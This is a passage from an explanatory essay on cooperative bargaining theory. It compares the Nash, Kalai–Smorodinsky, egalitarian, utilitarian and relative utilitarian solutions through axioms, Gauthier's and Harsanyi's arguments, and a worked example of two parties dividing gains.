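In the last row, Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection applies to their own rule, because B is worse off even though the possibilities have grown. This does not violate individual monotonicity, which protects only A in this case. A critic may ask why B deserves protection when A's ideal payoff stays the same but not when it rises. Strong monotonicity would protect B in both cases, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not satisfy it.

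These examples reflect a disagreement about whether a party's best possible payoff matters to fairness. A defender of Nash's rule would say it doesn't. A can get 90 only if B gets nothing, and B can always refuse, so A never had any prospect of 90. A therefore loses nothing of value when the law forbids that agreement, and has no claim to compensation when someone offers a deal worth (100, 0). A rule that responds to such agreements also gives A a reason to invent extravagant proposals and B a reason to have them banned.

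A defender of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses each party's best possible payoff to measure how much that party gives up. If the parties kept to (54.5, 36.4) after the law, A would get 91 per cent of its new best payoff and B would still get only 61 per cent. B could fairly complain that nearly all of the compromise now comes from B, which is a version of the objection that Luce and Raiffa raised against Nash's axiom. The complaint makes sense even if nobody expects A to get its best payoff, because that payoff serves as the top of a scale that starts at the disagreement payoff. Without some such scale, it is hard to say who has compromised more.

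Kalai and Smorodinsky saw the first example as a case of a party losing from better opportunities. A defender of Nash's rule can point out that going from their solution of (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) would raise the first party's gain by 30 per cent and lower the second's by only 9 per cent. On this view, the second party received 0.75 before because it would have had to give up a lot to help the first party, and it is not entitled to 0.75 now that it would have to give up much less.

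Neither example by itself forces a choice between the two axioms. Independence of irrelevant alternatives does not apply to the first, because the Nash solution for the larger set, (1, 0.7), is not in the smaller set. In the second example, individual monotonicity permits A to keep 50 after the cap. The axioms conflict because each applies to every bargaining problem and, together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, determines the whole rule.

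A supporter of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule need not reject independence altogether, though. If unchosen agreements are removed and the ideal point stays the same, the rule's choice does not change. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) derives the rule from axioms that include a restricted version of Nash's independence axiom and replace individual monotonicity with a condition about changes in the disagreement point. The two sides can therefore agree that most unchosen alternatives are irrelevant, while disagreeing about the few that determine a party's best possible payoff.

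It would be hard to settle this dispute by asking the parties, because A does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule in the original problem and under Nash's rule after the cap, while the reverse is true for B. Nalebuff (2019) warns that negotiators can pick whichever axioms favour their position. He also cites a 1986 result by Eric van Damme, in which a procedure for resolving such a clash between rival solutions leads to the Nash solution. This is a further strategic argument for Nash's rule, but it concerns parties who each argue for their own advantage, and an arbitrator may be looking for something else.

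### Gauthier's moral argument

The philosopher David Gauthier gave the rule its best-known moral defence in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As a contractarian, he tried to justify moral principles by showing that people would agree to them. In a Tanner lecture, he contrasted his project with that of John Rawls, who used principles of rational choice to develop a theory of justice. Gauthier wanted moral theory to be part of the theory of rational choice itself. He therefore had to argue that people who pursue their own interests would accept a fair rule, and could not just assume that bargainers care about fairness.

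The blog post *Morals by Agreement (Part 4)* (2010) summarises the two steps of the bargaining. Each party first claims the most it could possibly get of the gain from cooperation. The parties then look for the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, where a relative concession is the fraction of its claim that a party gives up. Gauthier called this principle minimax relative concession.

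A would begin by claiming 90 and B by claiming 60. They cannot both have what they claim, so at least one must concede something.

| Agreement | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 48) | 56% | 20% | 56% |
| (50, 40) | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| (54.5, 36.4) | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| (80, 16) | 11% | 73% | 73% |

Along the frontier, one party's concession can shrink only if the other's grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Each party then concedes 39 per cent of its claim and keeps 61 per cent, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* confirm that minimising the larger concession always gives this solution when there are two parties.

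The principle is attractive because neither party can object to its concession without demanding a larger one from the other. If B refused to give up 39 per cent, A would have to give up more than 39 per cent, and A could use any reason B gave for this to demand the same of B. This is a good argument if the parties' positions are otherwise equal. It is less clear why a self-interested bargainer who is more patient, or has less to fear from a breakdown, should care about relative concessions.

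Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, makes a related criticism. Gauthier assumed that all the bargainers want an agreement and are willing to make concessions to reach one. In her view, this gives them equal bargaining power and makes the bargaining strategically uninteresting. It also builds impartiality into the definition of a rational bargainer, so Gauthier assumes the morality he set out to derive. The Nash solution faces the same difficulty when its defenders stipulate that the parties must be equally patient.

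Game theory does not clearly support Gauthier's prediction either. The alternating-offers game leads equally patient parties to the Nash solution. Some games favour the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but the result depends on their rules. *Nash Demand Game and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, for instance, presents two variations on the demand game. One leads to the Nash solution. The other has several possible outcomes, depending on the probability of a breakdown, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome is the most robust.

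Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only part of justice. Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, stresses that Gauthier's principle applies only to what people gain from cooperating, beyond what each could have produced alone. It does not address whether the disagreement point was fair. If B would be badly off without a deal because A's ancestors took B's land, giving both parties the same percentage of their possible gains does nothing to correct this.

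Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier at first defended every part of the book against its critics, but stopped doing so in 1993, having already given up several key points. He later replaced the bargainers in his theory with people who deliberate together, and became more interested in the structure of society than in how to divide the gains from cooperation.

But he did not give up the rule for good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) cites his work from 2013 alongside the 1986 book as a defence of the same principle, which it calls the maximin proportionate gain solution. The newer name describes the rule by what the parties receive. The smallest fraction of its best possible gain that any party receives should be as large as possible.

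### Three or more parties

Nash's theorem extends easily to any number of parties, but Roth showed that the Kalai–Smorodinsky theorem does not. With three or more parties, no rule satisfies all of efficiency, symmetry and restricted monotonicity, even if scale invariance is not required.

His proof uses an example with three parties. They can sign a deal worth (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1), or hold a lottery between the two, and everyone gets 0 without a deal. The third party gets 1 from either deal, so every efficient agreement gives it 1. Now suppose the parties can also reach any other payoffs between 0 and 1 that total no more than 2. This larger problem is symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each party two thirds. The ideal point is (1, 1, 1) in both problems, so restricted monotonicity forbids any party's payoff from falling, but the third party's falls from 1 to two thirds.

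The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can be inefficient in such cases. In the smaller problem, it selects the best agreement that gives all three parties an equal fraction of their ideal payoffs, but no deal or lottery gives them equal payoffs above 0. The rule therefore picks (0, 0, 0), although a coin toss between the two deals would give the parties (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the third party can throw away part of its gain, as theorists usually assume, the rule instead picks (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). This is less absurd, but the third party still gets half a unit less than under the coin toss, and no one else gains.

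One repair, proposed by Imai (1983) in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, is to make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. In Roth's example, this rule selects (0.5, 0.5, 1). It is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant for any number of parties. Roth's result does not rule it out, because it satisfies individual monotonicity only for certain comparable problems. Gauthier's principle also selects (0.5, 0.5, 1) here, since every other agreement either is wasteful or gives the worst-off party less than half of its ideal payoff. Gauthier showed in 1985 that his rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can differ when there are more than two parties.

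In a larger group, some members may want to reopen the agreement among themselves. Suppose three people divide 100 dollars, and each values every dollar equally, except that the third has no use for more than 50. Their ideal payoffs are 100, 100 and 50, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 40, 40 and 20 dollars. The first person takes the 40 dollars and leaves. If the other two apply the rule again to the remaining 60, their ideal payoffs are 60 and 50, and they get about 33 and 27. The third person therefore has a reason to ask for a new division, which the second has a reason to resist.

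Under Nash's rule, each of the three gets a third of the money, and the two who remain would again divide their combined share equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this property reapplication stability and reports Terje Lensberg's 1988 theorem that the Nash solution is the only one that combines it with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. For someone designing a lasting agreement among many parties, reapplication stability is a better reason to prefer Nash's rule than the claim that unchosen alternatives are irrelevant. But the encyclopedia also credits Gauthier's rule with an advantage that Nash's lacks. When people join or leave the group under Gauthier's rule, the change never makes some of the remaining members better off and others worse off.

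## The egalitarian solution gives both parties equal gains

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, adding a deal worth (100, 0) costs B about 2 units, because it raises the best payoff that A could hope for. The egalitarian solution avoids this problem, since it does not depend on ideal payoffs. It is the best agreement at which both parties gain the same amount:

x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂.

On a graph, the solution is the point where a 45-degree line from the disagreement point leaves the feasible set. For A and B, the line crosses the middle stretch of the frontier, where x = 0.8(100 − x). Both parties therefore get 80/1.8, or about 44.4, if we can measure their utilities in a common unit. They can reach (44.4, 44.4) with a lottery that gives an 89 per cent chance of signing (40, 48) and an 11 per cent chance of signing (80, 16). B does better here than under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and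 A does worse.

The egalitarian solution is one of the proportional solutions, a family that Ehud Kalai first characterised in 1977, according to Rachmilevitch's *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (2012). A proportional solution fixes two positive numbers, p₁ and p₂, for all bargaining problems and selects the largest feasible gains in the ratio p₁ to p₂. For example, if A must always gain twice as much as B, the solution is (61.5, 30.8). The egalitarian solution is the case in which p₁ = p₂.

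### Options that grow over time

The egalitarian solution satisfies strong monotonicity, so neither party loses when the feasible set grows. If both parties can gain 44.4 in the smaller set, they can still do so in the larger one, so the best equal gain cannot fall. Adding the deal worth (100, 0) leaves the solution at (44.4, 44.4), while adding one worth (60, 40) would raise it to (45.7, 45.7).

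This is attractive to parties who will deal with each other for years. Suppose that A and B are companies that keep discovering new joint projects. Under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a new project could reduce one company's gain, and that company may try to hide or block it. Under equal gains, neither company has this reason to hide or block a project. But the axiom only rules out losses and does not guarantee anyone a share of the improvement. A gets nothing for discovering (100, 0), so A has little reason to look for such projects.

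Kıbrıs proves that, for two parties, the egalitarian solution is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak efficiency and translation invariance. Translation invariance is the part of scale invariance that concerns zero points. If we add a constant to all of one party's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, that party's payoff in the solution must change by the same constant.

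The proof resembles the one for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but the small symmetric set inside the polygon is now a square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (44.4, 44.4). When we add back the rest of the polygon, both ideal payoffs rise, so individual monotonicity would not guarantee that either party keeps 44.4. Strong monotonicity still guarantees each party at least 44.4, and since (44.4, 44.4) is on the frontier, neither can get more without the other getting less.

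The proportional solutions can also be derived by combining Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with Kalai–Smorodinsky's individual monotonicity. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states this result as a version of Kalai's theorem that Roth improved. The theorem also assumes that both parties gain, that small changes in the feasible set do not make the solution jump, and that multiplying both parties' payoffs by the same number multiplies the solution by that number. The last condition replaces scale invariance, which also covers rescaling one party's payoffs alone. Someone who finds both independence and individual monotonicity convincing can therefore keep them, but only by accepting interpersonal comparison.

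### Settling part of the deal first

Kalai's other argument concerns negotiations that proceed in stages. Suppose that S is a subset of T and both have the disagreement point d. The axiom of step-by-step negotiation requires that

F(T, d) = F(T, F(S, d)).

The parties can solve the smaller problem first, then use its solution as the disagreement point for the larger one, and they will reach the same outcome as if they had settled everything at once.

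For example, suppose A and B begin with a small matter in which they can divide 40 units however they like. All three rules give each party 20, and (20, 20) becomes the disagreement point for the full problem.

| Rule | Settling everything at once | Settling (20, 20) first |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 40) | (47.5, 42) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (54.5, 36.4) | (51.0, 39.2) |
| Egalitarian | (44.4, 44.4) | (44.4, 44.4) |

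Under the first two rules, the early settlement leaves A a few units worse off, so A has a reason to refuse it, even though it would protect both parties if the later talks failed. Under the egalitarian rule, each party gains another 24.4 units.

Rachmilevitch uses this kind of protection to characterise the proportional solutions. In his version, the parties know that they can reach any agreement in S and are waiting to learn whether the rest of T will become available. He requires that they always be able to sign an interim contract that improves both of their fallback positions without changing the final agreement in either case. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates this axiom. The parties could instead sign two contracts now, one for S and one for T, but Rachmilevitch answers that such contracts may be complicated and costly, and that they offer no protection if the talks break down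 before the parties learn which case they are in.

Step-by-step negotiation also explains why the ratio of gains has to be the same in every problem. Suppose a rule divides 3 units by giving A 2 and B 1. If there are 6 units, the parties can divide the first 3 the same way. The remaining problem is the same as the first with a new starting point, so by translation invariance they divide it 2 to 1 again, and A gets 4 in total and B gets 2. The same reasoning covers 9 units, 12 units and so on, and strong monotonicity extends the ratio to the amounts in between.

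We still have to extend the ratio to feasible sets of other shapes. Rachmilevitch shows that the rule must select the outer corner of any rectangle whose sides are in the ratio 2 to 1. If we place such a rectangle inside the feasible set and enlarge it until its corner touches the frontier, strong monotonicity guarantees both parties at least what they get at that corner. If we also require symmetry, the ratio must be 1 to 1.

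The two axioms are closely related. Nobody will accept less in the second stage than they secured in the first. So if negotiating in stages leads to the same result as settling everything at once, nobody can get less from T than from S, as strong monotonicity requires.

### The argument from complaints

The moral case for equal gains is that neither party can complain that it gained less than the other. Either party could have blocked the agreement, so the surplus depends equally on both. In *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, Samet and Kalai (1985) describe the idea as equal compensation for cooperating. They extend it to larger groups whose members can also make deals in smaller coalitions, and show that, given some weak axioms, the egalitarian solutions are again the only monotonic ones.

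Lahiri (1991), in *The Average Welfare Fair and Egaliterian Solutions for Bargaining Problems*, makes the argument precise by requiring each party to gain at least as much as the other parties gain on average. If three people gain 10, 20 and 30, the first can complain, because the other two gain 25 on average. Whenever the gains are unequal, the person with the smallest gain can make this complaint. Lahiri shows that the egalitarian solution is the only weakly efficient rule that satisfies the requirement.

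A maximin principle, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible, also leads to equal gains, much as Gauthier's principle leads to equal relative concessions. This gives the rule a second justification, concern for whoever benefits least. The two justifications can lead to different agreements when one party can gain more without reducing the other's gain.

### Unused improvements

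Suppose (40, 48) is the only deal on offer, and either party can throw away part of its gain. The feasible set is then a rectangle with its outer corner at (40, 48). The largest equal gains are (40, 40), so the egalitarian solution discards 8 units of B's gain without helping A. Weak efficiency allows this because no other agreement makes both parties better off.

The usual repair is a lexicographic refinement, like the one Imai proposed for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. It first maximizes the smaller gain and then, among the agreements that achieve this, maximizes the larger gain. In the rectangle it selects (40, 48). In the original problem it still selects (44.4, 44.4), because any further gain for one party would reduce the other's gain.

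But the refined rule loses the properties that made equal gains attractive to long-term partners. Suppose (40, 48) is the only deal at first, and the other three then become available. B's payoff falls from 48 to 44.4, which violates strong monotonicity. Rachmilevitch notes that the refinement also violates step-by-step negotiation. For example, if the parties can later divide 100 units freely, they get (50, 50) by settling everything at once, but (46, 54) if they settle (40, 48) first.

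A small change in the available agreements can also cause a large change in the refined rule's solution. Suppose the rectangle's vertical side leans outwards slightly, so that A could get 41 if B got nothing. The solution moves from (40, 48) to about (40.2, 40.2), and B loses nearly 8 units so that A can gain less than a fifth of a unit.

How much this matters depends on how often such problems arise. Carvalho considers it natural to study only feasible sets whose boundaries have no horizontal or vertical stretches. These sets represent cases where everyone always benefits from more of the good. On them, the egalitarian solution is fully efficient, and Carvalho proves that Kalai's theorem no longer needs the continuity axiom.

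Rectangles are still an important test because each contains its own ideal point, so the parties have nothing to disagree about. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* lists axioms that include efficiency in such conflict-free problems. If the parties consider only agreements that leave neither worse off than no deal, the utilitarian rule is the only one that satisfies all the axioms. If we weaken the efficiency requirement to weak efficiency, the egalitarian solution is the only other rule that qualifies. In a single deal, A seems to have no good objection to B keeping the 8 units. The case for discarding them depends on the incentives of parties who expect their options to change.

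### The cost in total gain

In the running example, equal gains lower the total only modestly, from a maximum of 96 at (80, 16) to 88.9 at (44.4, 44.4). But suppose the only two deals are worth (10, 10) and (100, 9). The egalitarian solution is (10, 10), because any step towards the second deal would leave B with less than 10. A then has a serious complaint about giving up 90 units so that B can keep one, and the fact that they gained equally does not answer it.

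One reply is that A could pay B. If the parties could transfer payoffs freely, they would choose the second deal and get 54.5 each, so the loss occurs only when such payments are impossible or limited.

Another reply is that long-term partners can combine several matters. Suppose a second matter offers deals worth (10, 10) and (9, 100). Settling each matter separately and permanently gives the parties (20, 20), while settling them together gives (109, 109). Step-by-step negotiation is compatible with the larger agreement because, under the axiom, the first settlement is a fallback that the parties can replace if both agree.

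Neither reply helps in a one-off deal without payments. A compromise in such deals is to give the smaller gain extra weight but not absolute priority. Kıbrıs mentions a class of rules that mix the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions in this way, introduced by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson in 1994. For example, a rule that counts the smaller gain twice and the larger gain once still selects (44.4, 44.4) for A and B, but it selects (100, 9) in the extreme case. This rule violates strong monotonicity, since B would have received 10 if the second deal had never been available.

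### Gains and final positions

The egalitarian solution equalises the parties' gains, but their final payoffs may still be very unequal. If A could get 20 without a deal and B still nothing, the solution would move from (44.4, 44.4) to (55.6, 35.6). *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) requires a party's payoff to rise with its own disagreement payoff and, in a stronger version, to fall when another party's disagreement payoff rises. A critic would object that the agreement preserves whatever advantage A had before bargaining.

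Attributing the egalitarian solution to John Rawls, as the economist Saglam does, is misleading if the parties start from unequal positions. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes a Rawlsian rule, which maximises the lowest utility, from the egalitarian rule, which equalises gains from the baseline. If A had 20 without a deal and B had 0, the Rawlsian rule would still choose (44.4, 44.4), so A would gain 24.4 and B would gain 44.4.

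The problem gets worse if an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. Suppose A owns 10,000 dollars, B owns 1,000, and both benefit equally from equal percentage increases in their wealth. They can divide 1,100 dollars if they agree. Equal gains in utility then require A to get 1,000 dollars and B only 100, since each becomes 10 per cent richer. Equal gains in dollars would give each 550, which is better for B but leaves the gap in their wealth at 9,000 dollars.

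Defenders can reply that a rule for dividing the gains from one agreement should not have to correct every earlier inequality. If A starts far ahead, the rule that maximises the lowest final position would also leave A with no reason to sign, because it gives B everything B can get and A only the disagreement payoff. B would then lose the benefits of cooperation. This is a good reason not to require equal final positions in a voluntary agreement, but it does not show that the gains should be equal when one party is much poorer.

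A more moderate rule would favour the party that starts behind. Rachmilevitch describes a rule that gives equal gains when the disagreement payoffs are close, and otherwise gives the party with the better fallback twice the other's gain. This rule satisfies all of his axioms except translation invariance. Suppose we reverse it, so that the party with the worse fallback gains twice as much unless the gap is 10 units or less. If A starts at 20 and B at 0, a single settlement gives (42.9, 45.7). But if the parties first settle on (30, 20), the gap is 10, so they split the remaining gains equally and end at (50, 40). B would have a reason to refuse any interim agreement that narrowed the gap.

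## The utilitarian solution maximises the total

The utilitarian solution is the agreement at which the two parties' gains have the largest sum. In symbols, it maximises

(x₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂).

Since d₁ and d₂ are the same for every agreement, this is equivalent to maximising x₁ + x₂.

The utilitarian solution is (80, 16), where the total utility is highest, at 96. Each extra unit for A reduces B's utility by 0.3 or 0.8 units before that point and by 1.6 units after it. The total is 90.9 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, 90 under Nash's and 88.9 under the egalitarian one. The parties need no lottery, because (80, 16) is one of the four deals. But A gets five times as much as B, and adding their utilities requires a common unit.

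### Harsanyi's theorem

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that one should add utilities up. They credit John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for adding them. Harsanyi also derived the Nash solution from Zeuthen's principle.

The economist Abram Bergson had proposed that a judge of social welfare could use any formula that fitted the judge's ethical values. In response, Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a few premises leave the judge much less freedom. In the case of A and B, both parties' preferences, and those of the arbitrator who chooses for them, must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The arbitrator must also respect what the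 parties want, by being indifferent whenever both parties are and preferring any prospect that is better for one party and no worse for the other.

Let W be the value that the arbitrator assigns to an agreement. Since the arbitrator is indifferent whenever both parties are, W depends only on the pair of payoffs. A coin toss between (40, 48) and (80, 16) gives the parties expected payoffs of (60, 32), so W(60, 32) must be exactly halfway between W(40, 48) and W(80, 16). The same reasoning applies to any two agreements and any probabilities, which means that W cannot curve anywhere. Apart from a constant, it must have the form

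W = a·x₁ + b·x₂,

and the weights a and b must be positive, because the arbitrator prefers whatever is better for one party and no worse for the other.

The theorem does not determine the weights. The arbitrator chooses (80, 16) if a is between 0.8 and 1.6 times b, and (40, 48) if it is between 0.3 and 0.8 times b. More extreme weights lead to (90, 0) or (0, 60). No weights make the Nash solution, (50, 40), the single best agreement. It is among the best only if a is 0.8 times b, and then every point between (40, 48) and (80, 16) is equally good. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, so all three rules conflict with Harsanyi's premises here.

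The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes Harsanyi's separate argument for equal weights. He argued that someone who judges impartially chooses as if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position, and that if they are rational, they maximise average utility.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, note that most applied welfare analysis is based on Harsanyi's weighted sum, and argue that it can overlook distribution. With equal weights, the arbitrator is indifferent between (96, 0) and (48, 48). A critic who finds this unacceptable has to reject one of the premises, most likely the one about the arbitrator. It seems reasonable for a person to judge a gamble by the average value of its results, but less obvious that an arbitrator choosing for two people should do so when the gamble gives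 both of them a chance.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that Harsanyi's results extend poorly to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, the standard theory among economists, in which people form their own probabilities. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and B is 90 per cent sure that it will not. They consider a bet of 10 units, which costs each of them 2 units to arrange. Each expects to gain 6 units, so both want to bet, but the bet lowers their total by 4 units whatever the weather. An arbitrator who maximises the total has to overrule a preference that both parties share.

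### Agreeing before or after an uncertainty resolves

Another argument for the sum concerns the timing of agreements. Suppose a fair coin toss will decide which deals A and B can choose from. If it lands heads, they choose from the usual four deals. If it lands tails, their positions are reversed, and the deals are worth (60, 0), (48, 40), (16, 80) and (0, 90). They can apply their rule after the toss, or they can apply it beforehand to contracts that specify what they will do in each case.

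| Rule | Expected payoffs if they wait | Expected payoffs if they settle now |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (45, 45) | (48, 48) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (45.5, 45.5) | (48, 48) |
| Egalitarian | (44.4, 44.4) | (48, 48) |
| Utilitarian | (48, 48) | (48, 48) |

Before the toss, the parties' positions are symmetric, and the best contract that treats them equally gives (80, 16) on heads and (16, 80) on tails. All four rules select this contract. After the toss, only the utilitarian rule still selects the outcome the contract prescribes.

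The other rules leave both parties with lower expected payoffs than they could have, because they trade one party's payoff against the other's at different rates in the two situations. On heads, Nash's rule selects (50, 40), where A could gain one more unit if B gave up 0.8. On tails, it selects (40, 50), where B could gain one more unit if A gave up 0.8. If the parties agree before the toss to make both changes, each expects to gain 0.1 units. Such exchanges remain possible unless a rule uses the same rate in every situation, and a rule that does so maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs.

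Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Suppose that the parties will face problem S with probability p and problem T otherwise, and write pS + (1 − p)T for the set of expected payoffs that their contracts can give. A rule is linear if

F(pS + (1 − p)T) = p·F(S) + (1 − p)·F(T),

so that settling early and settling late have the same expected result. Myerson proved that any efficient, linear rule must be utilitarian. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights can be unequal, and symmetry makes them equal.

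The parties can also disagree about when to settle. Suppose that on tails they divide 100 units as they like. Under Nash's rule, waiting gives them (50, 45) and settling now gives (49, 49), so A wants to wait and B wants to settle. Myerson's other theorem weakens linearity to concavity, which requires only that neither party lose by settling early. Among efficient rules that satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, only utilitarian and egalitarian rules are concave. The egalitarian rule meets this requirement in the example, because settling early raises both payoffs from 47.2 to 49.

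A defender of another rule can reply that the parties should sign an early contract when it is better for both of them, and that the rule doesn't have to change. This works if they meet before the coin lands. But people often discover they have something to bargain about only after they know who is in the stronger position, when an early contract is no longer possible. The utilitarian solution also becomes harder to defend then. If the coin has landed heads and there is no contract, B has to accept 16 for the sake of a payoff that B would have received on tails.

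### Whether B would agree

The utilitarian rule ignores what the parties could get without a deal. If B's fallback rises from 0 to 10, the Nash solution moves from (50, 40) to (43.75, 45), while the utilitarian solution stays at (80, 16). If B's fallback rises to 20, the utilitarian solution is still (80, 16), so B does better by refusing.

The obvious fix is to maximise the sum only over agreements that both parties would accept. This gives (75, 20), a total of 95. A then takes the whole gain, and B is indifferent between signing and walking away. The fix also brings back the problem of timing. Suppose that tails reverses the positions, so that A has the fallback of 20. The parties then expect (47.5, 47.5) if they wait for the coin toss and (48, 48) if they settle before it.

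For this reason, many authors deny that the unrestricted sum is a bargaining solution. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, defines a bargaining solution as requiring every party's consent, and says that this distinguishes it from a social choice function, which has no disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, likewise consider only agreements that leave no party worse off than disagreement. They add that a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger position, which a sum of payoffs does not reflect. In their application, the bargainers are moral theories between which a person is undecided. The theories cannot walk away, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt allow that the utilitarian optimum might also count as a solution.

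One reply from defenders of the sum is that the parties can make side payments. If A can pay B in units that both value equally, they can sign (80, 16) even when B's fallback is 20. Their total gain is then 76, and a payment of 42 from A to B gives each of them a gain of 38. This is a good reason to choose the deal with the largest total whenever such payments are possible. However, the utilitarian rule selects only the deal, so the parties need another rule to set the payment. Any payment between 4 and 80 leaves neither party worse off than without a deal, and the total gain is the same for all of them.

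An outside party can also supply the payments. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses the sum of rewards to measure how well learning agents cooperate, and adds a planning agent that gives them extra rewards and punishments. With the planner, the agents learned to cooperate in games where they would otherwise have learned mostly to exploit each other. The planner changes what each agent gains from cooperating, so the agents do not have to aim to maximise the total.

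Pivato replies that the gains even out over many dealings. He imagines a person who expects an endless series of bargaining problems and is equally likely to have each role in them, such as landlord or tenant, employer or employee. Whatever the problems are, the rule that maximises the sum also maximises this person's expected utility, so a society of such people would choose it unanimously. If they repeatedly faced the problem of A and B, each would average 48 units under the utilitarian rule and 45 under Nash's.

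The argument depends mostly on the assumption about roles. Most tenants are not landlords half the time, and someone who is always in B's position would average 16 units under the utilitarian rule and 40 under Nash's. Even people who change places need a reason to keep their promise when it is their turn to get 16, such as a binding contract or the risk of being excluded from later deals.

Harsanyi's impartial judge suggests a further reply, which does not require the parties to actually change places. If A and B did not know which of them they were, each would expect 48 from (80, 16) and 45 from (50, 40), so they would agree on (80, 16). Pivato doubts that people can and will pretend not to know their own circumstances, which is why he replaced the pretence with real uncertainty about the future. Someone who accepts the thought experiment has a reason to think (80, 16) is fair, but B, who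 knows which party B is, still has no self-interested reason to sign. The argument is therefore more useful to an arbitrator who can impose an outcome than to two parties who are both free to leave.

### Relative utilitarianism

Under the plain sum, a party can gain by exaggerating. If B doubles all of B's reported utilities, (40, 48) counts as (40, 96) and has the largest total, so B gets 48 instead of 16. The relative utilitarian solution prevents this by first rescaling each party's utility so that no deal counts as 0 and the party's ideal payoff counts as 1. It then maximises the sum of the rescaled gains:

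(x₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) + (x₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule makes these same two fractions equal. Relative utilitarianism maximises their sum, so it allows one party to lose a little if the other gains more.

At (40, 48), A gets 44 per cent of its ideal payoff of 90 and B gets 80 per cent of its ideal payoff of 60, for a total of 124 per cent. At (80, 16), the percentages are 89 and 27, for a total of 116. Relative utilitarianism therefore picks (40, 48), which gives B more than any of the four main solutions does. It still picks (40, 48) if B's fallback is 20.

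Rescaling the utilities amounts to choosing the weights that Harsanyi left open. Pivato derives the rescaling from the idea that a neutral arbitrator should find it equally bad to give everything to A or everything to B. If (90, 0) and (0, 60) are equally good, 90 units for A must count as much as 60 units for B, so A's weight is two thirds of B's. This is in the range that leads to (40, 48). Pivato thinks this condition is reasonable for an arbitrator but not for the bargainers, because even people who strongly support equality tend to consider their own dictatorship slightly less bad than anyone else's. Karni and Weymark (2024) reach the same rule by adding a different impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. It applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent.

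A version of Myerson's argument also leads to relative utilitarianism. Baris (2018), in *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, derives it from Nash's other three axioms and a weak form of linearity, which replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives. The weak form cannot cover every uncertainty, though. In the coin toss with reversed positions, relative utilitarianism gives the parties (44, 44) if they wait and (48, 48) if they settle now, a bigger loss from waiting than under any rule in the table.

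The dependence on ideal payoffs also has the odd effect that a party can gain by losing its best options. Under the imaginary law that caps A's payoff at 60, both ideal payoffs are 60, so the two parties' units count equally, and the solution moves from (40, 48) to (60, 32), a gain of 20 units for A. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the same law lowers A's payoff by about 10 units, which is the expected direction. If the law is repealed, A loses the 20 units, although the possibilities have improved and B's ideal payoff has not changed. Relative utilitarianism therefore violates individual monotonicity as well as independence.

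### The argument in "Rational Bargaining"

Peitler builds a case for relative utilitarianism on the same objection to lotteries in arbitration that counted against Nash's rule. His *Rational Bargaining* (manuscript April 2024, preprint September 2026) calls a solution rational if it chooses the best agreements according to some preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The preference may differ from one bargaining problem to the next. A solution may select several agreements, in which case the arbitrator is indifferent between them.

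Two of his six axioms express this kind of rationality. "No benefit of randomization" requires that an agreement that is among the best when lotteries are impossible remain among the best when they are possible. Convexity requires that if two agreements are both best, any possible lottery between them also be best.

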